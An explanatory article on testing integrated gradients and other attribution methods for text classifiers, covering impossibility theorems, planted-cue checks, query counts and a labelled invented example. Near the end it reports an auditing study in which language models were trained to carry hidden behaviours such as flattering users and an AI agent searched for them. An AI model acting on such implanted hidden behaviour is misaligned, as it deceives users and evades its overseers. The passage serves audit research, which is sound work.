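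*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, by Madsen and colleagues, uses both kinds of result as evidence against explaining ordinary trained models. It also cites the random-guessing theorem to argue that faithful importance scores for such models may be impossible. That claim goes beyond the theorem, which covers only complete and linear methods. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* says a fully general impossibility result is unobtainable, because most attribution methods identify linear models correctly.

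### Models for which IG is exact

For a linear model $F(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the gradient is the same everywhere, so IG needs only a single step to give feature $i$ its score of $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. A sentiment classifier is linear in this sense if its logit adds up a weight for every occurrence of a word. With a baseline of no words, each score is the word's weight times its count, and deleting every occurrence of the word would change the logit by exactly that amount. Han and colleagues criticise IG for returning the weight times the input rather than the weight, but dividing the score by $x_i - x'_i$ recovers the weight of any feature that differs from its baseline.

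If the classifier converts this logit into a probability, IG on the probability divides the total change among the words in the same proportions. The ranking and signs stay correct, but a score no longer equals the effect of deleting the word.

ReLU networks without bias terms are another convenient case. Srinivas and Fleuret use the fact that multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to the input, and IG with a zero baseline equals gradient × input, however many steps are used. Transformers don't have this property, because attention weights and layer normalisation don't scale in proportion to their input.

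Being almost linear is not enough. The function

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 0.01\sin\big(1000(x_1 - x_2)\big)$$

never differs from $x_1 + x_2$ by more than 0.01, so no ordinary test of its outputs would distinguish the two. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, IG gives scores of 11 and −9 instead of 1 and 1. The ripple is invisible along the line, where $x_1 = x_2$, but its slope is large in the directions that leave it. Such ripples also defeat plain gradients, as Günther and colleagues prove, and averaging over many points doesn't protect IG when the ripple has the same slope at all of them.

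Exact scores can also be less informative than a user expects. In an additive model, the IG score for "good" is the true difference between that word's contribution and the baseline's, but the contribution of "great" could still be anything. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for SHAP. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution correctly in additive models, but if those contributions can be arbitrarily complicated, its scores at one input may not rule out any pattern of predictions at other inputs.

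Like the random-guessing theorem, the other negative results each prove that the method fails for some model, neighbourhood or goal. They refute the claim that IG can be trusted on every network because it satisfies the axioms, but they don't show that IG is wrong about a particular sentiment classifier, which might be close to additive along the whole path or might contain ripples like the one above.

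## Checking integrated gradients before trusting it on a real task

Neither the theorems nor the tests on other models can tell a developer whether integrated gradients (IG) works on their own text classifier. A developer can test this directly:

1. Write down the question, including what change in the text it concerns.
2. If the question names a word, change that word in real texts, rerun the model, and stop there.
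3. Otherwise, choose several attribution methods and configurations to compare.
4. Plant a cue of the suspected kind in a copy of the training data, retrain, and confirm that the new model uses it.
5. Keep the method that ranks the planted cue highest. If none does well, don't use any of them.
6. Apply that method to the original model and list the words it ranks highest.
7. Replace those words and compare the effect with that of replacing random words.

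*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) similarly recommends a "dry run" of the planned methods on models that are certain to use known features.

### Questions that need no attribution

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a film-review classifier relies on numerical ratings such as "8/10". Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested this in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* by editing 100 reviews that contained ratings. Deleting the rating changed 9% of predictions. Reversing it, so that 8 became 2, changed 34%, and using the most extreme opposite rating changed 38%. Deletion alone would have greatly understated how much the model depended on ratings. The developer's question therefore has to specify the change, for example "How often would the prediction change if the reviewer had given the opposite rating?"

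Editing the input can also reveal patterns that a heat-map can't show by shading individual words. The same researchers studied a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. They reworded questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?" as "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, but only 23% changed.

A developer who already has a list of words to check can skip attribution and replace the words, because replacement measures what an attribution can at best estimate. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied hate-speech detection with models including BERT and Qwen3. They replaced words for one social group with words for another and measured how much the predicted probability changed. They then checked which of 16 variants of attribution methods gave high scores to the original words when this change was large. Occlusion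 and several methods that take the length of each token's vector did well, while methods that average the vector's coordinates did much worse. IG is not among the methods they name as best. They also found attributions unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models.

### How many queries are enough

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* and calculate how many runs of the model it takes. Suppose one numerical feature can increase by up to $\delta$, and the model's output can change by at most $L$ per unit of that feature. Call the original output 0. The user wants to know whether the output stays at 0 throughout this range or reaches at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere.

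If the output reaches $\varepsilon$ at some point, it must stay above 0 for a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side. A query at a random point in the range therefore has a chance of $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ of landing where the output is above 0. The chance that at least one of $n$ queries does so is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If $2\varepsilon/(L\delta) = 0.1$, 22 queries detect the dependence with probability $1 - 0.9^{22}$, or about 90%. The test never gives a false alarm, because an output that stays at 0 can't exceed 0.

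The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. With $p$ features, the chance of detection from a single query falls to $(2\varepsilon/(L\delta))^p$. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a watermark covering ten pixels, with $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Each query then has a $0.4^{10}$ chance of detecting it, or about one in 10,000. They estimate that a 90% chance of detection takes roughly 20,000 queries. The formula gives 88% for 20,000 queries and 90% for 22,000.

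Their proof overlooks outputs that peak at the edge of the range, where half of the stretch of inputs that would reveal the dependence lies outside the range. In the one-feature example, 22 random queries would then detect the dependence only 68% of the time, and a 90% chance would require 45. For ten features with a peak in the corner, the same chance would require about 22 million. Evenly spaced queries avoid this problem. Eleven are certain to detect the dependence in the one-feature example, as are 59,049 (three values per feature) in the ten-feature one.

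The same reasoning applies to sampling texts, although words don't have a limit like $L$. If replacing a word changes the prediction in a share $q$ of the texts that contain it, $n$ of those texts chosen at random include at least one such change with probability $1 - (1-q)^n$. A 90% chance again takes 22 texts for $q = 0.1$, and 230 for $q = 0.01$.

Testing one word takes little compute, but a vocabulary of 30,000 words contains about 450 million pairs. Attribution can narrow the search when nobody knows which words to test.

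### An invented example

A company's classifier labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It is 94% accurate on ordinary test reviews but only 85% accurate on reviews from a new city. The developer first suspects that the word "Mexican" pushes predictions towards "negative". She replaces it with "Italian" in 230 reviews, and no prediction changes. If the swap changed the prediction in even 1% of such reviews, she would probably have seen it happen at least once, so she rules out this explanation without using integrated gradients.

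She now suspects that the model relies on some other ordinary word, but doesn't know which. To one copy of the training data, she adds reviews labelled negative if they contain "Tuesday" and positive if they contain "Thursday", whatever else they say. In a second copy, the label depends on the order of two common words. She retrains a model on each copy and checks on new reviews that swapping the planted words reverses nearly every prediction.

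She then compares four candidates. She includes two baselines for IG because, as Bilodeau and colleagues point out, nobody can know the right one in advance without strong knowledge of the dataset and model.

| Candidate | Planted word ranked first | Precision@2 on the planted pair |
|---|---|---|
| IG, unknown-word baseline | 93% | 0.84 |
| IG, mask baseline | 78% | 0.52 |
| Gradient norm | 91% | 0.66 |
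| Occlusion | 96% | 0.61 |

These numbers are invented, and gradient norm might well perform best on a real BERT model. Both tests are worth including because a method can pass the easier one and fail the harder one, as gradient × input did when Bastings and colleagues tested it on an LSTM.

The developer chooses IG with the unknown-word baseline and checks that the scores add up to the change in output. She then runs IG on the reviews from the new city that the original model got wrong. Three words often rank near the top, so she replaces each with several unrelated words in turn, and does the same with random words from the same reviews.

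| Word | Predictions changed by replacing it | Predictions changed by replacing a random word |
|---|---|---|
| delivery | 26% | 2% |
| rude | 3% | 2% |
| parking | 2% | 2% |

Replacing the word "delivery" confirms that the model relies on it. The training reviews include many complaints about late deliveries, and the model has learned to treat the word itself as a complaint.

For the other two words, IG and replacement disagree. The developer looks at the logits, since a prediction can weaken a lot without changing its label. In "The waiter was rude and overcharged us", the logit for "negative" is 3.0, and IG gives "rude" 1.3 and "overcharged" 1.2. Replacing "rude" lowers the logit to 2.9 and replacing "overcharged" lowers it to 2.8, but replacing both lowers it to 0.4. The model uses both words, as the IG scores indicated, but replacing one at a time didn't show this because either word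 alone keeps the logit high.

The logit barely changes when she replaces "parking", either alone or together with other high-scoring words. When she switches IG to the mask baseline, "parking" drops to fifteenth place. She concludes that its high score came from the choice of baseline and removes it from her list.

The developer should also alter the text in more than one way. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced tokens instead of deleting them, their conclusion about attention weights changed in 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. They also excluded replacements that signal a particular label. The evidence is stronger when the deletion and replacement tests agree, as they did for a Qwen model with win rates of about 77% on both.

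If a language model writes the replacements, it might change the classifier's label by exploiting the classifier's own shortcuts, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn about their editor. For example, if the classifier treats "delivery" as a sign of a negative review, an editor asked to make a review negative might insert that word. The prediction would change, but that wouldn't show the replaced word had mattered.

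Replacing the top-scoring words reveals words that IG scored too high, but not words it scored too low. The developer should therefore also replace some low-scoring words. If this changes predictions about as often as replacing the top words does, the ranking isn't helping. A near-zero score alone doesn't show that a word has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of clinical trials for inferring from near-zero SHAP scores that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results.

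### Where the researchers' advice conflicts

The researchers who tested IG most thoroughly disagree about what to do instead. Bastings and colleagues recommend planting the kind of shortcut you expect and seeing which method finds it. For BERT, they advise using gradient norm if the question is whether a simple combination of tokens could determine the label. Madsen and colleagues distrust results from a model trained on altered data. They would train the model to accept masked text, then measure each method on that same model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then querying the model to answer it.

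The first two approaches can lead to opposite choices. On the mask-trained RoBERTa model for short film reviews, signed IG and occlusion both did far better than gradient norm, so a developer following Madsen and colleagues would prefer one of those two. The approaches disagree partly because their tests measure different things. When only the words that support a prediction are masked, a method scores better for getting the signs right, whereas in a planted-shortcut test it scores better for ranking the shortcut tokens first.

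Madsen and colleagues are right that success on a retrained copy is weaker evidence than success on the model in question. But their alternative, training with masks, also requires a new model if the existing one wasn't trained that way. Mask training seems better for a classifier that hasn't been released yet, because the developer can test the version people will use. If the classifier is already in use, planting a shortcut in a retrained copy at least rules out methods that fail on the same architecture and similar data.

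Direct queries are best when the question names a word, and they can also make a search with IG safer. If the developer uses IG only to choose which words to replace, and draws conclusions only from how the model's output changes, a misleading score mostly wastes queries. The random-guessing theorem is then less of a concern, because it applies to conclusions drawn from the scores alone. It still matters for cues that IG ranks too low for anyone to test.

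### From a planted cue to an unknown one

The procedure's main weakness is that the developer chooses the planted cue. A method that finds a planted word such as "Tuesday" may still miss the cues the original model relies on.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this problem on images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and made an artificial signal predict one class. The signal was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a model used the signal, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. A "spurious" model switched to the class the signal predicted more than 85% of the time, while a "normal" model did so less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

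They then compared heat-maps from the two kinds of model using a visual similarity score, where 1 means identical. The table shows IG's results for the hospital tag.

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
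| Spurious and normal models' maps of untagged images | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

On the dog photographs, IG's map matched the tag almost as well when the model ignored it as when the model relied on it. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily have concluded in both cases that the model relied on it. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

The last row represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and only looks at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can't reliably reveal the problem in this situation. The numbers support this less directly than the conclusion suggests. By their own rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.35 is weak, so the two models' maps did look different. But a developer usually has no normal model to compare against, and two normal models' maps might differ too. More fundamentally, an attribution can't highlight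 a tag that isn't in the image.

They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a model. People who didn't know about the spurious signal gave spurious models a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three explanation methods, so they became less confident but did not clearly reject the models. Among people who knew about the signal, only those using a method that tests for named concepts rejected the models, with a median of 2. The study included SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, but not IG. An earlier study of images, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), showed people IG's maps. It found that they were uncertain about models with spurious cues, and suggests that people may not make reliable decisions even when a method can diagnose such a cue.

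*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general this negative result is and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious correlations. It also evaluates these methods by comparing models with and without the cue, so even a good result wouldn't show how a developer with only one model should recognise the problem.

The closest test of IG on text with cues unknown to the user is a small study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues. Participants using IG found fewer than a third of the planted words, even though they ran the model about 22 times on average. Later GPT-2 experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues used more realistic planted cues, though the experimenters knew what they were. An actor's name affected predictions noticeably even when it appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews. When a fifth of its appearances in training had the "wrong" label, the name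 still lowered accuracy by 4% on reviews with the opposite sentiment. A developer can plant similarly weak cues, but should then score the attribution methods only on texts where swapping the cue changes the output, because the cue may have no effect on the model elsewhere.

A tool that finds a behaviour planted in a model in one way may be little help when a model has acquired the same behaviour differently. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 larger language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users. They then had an AI agent look for the behaviour without telling it what the behaviour was. IG was not among the agent's tools. On one set of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, tools that inspect a model's internals raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned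 the same behaviours from example conversations, success stayed at about 34%.

A developer can estimate this risk with a blind test. A colleague plants a different kind of cue from the one she used to choose the method, without telling her what it is. If she used days of the week, for example, the colleague could plant a name. The developer then searches for the cue using the chosen method and replacements. If she can't find it, she shouldn't treat finding no shortcuts in the original model as evidence that it has none.
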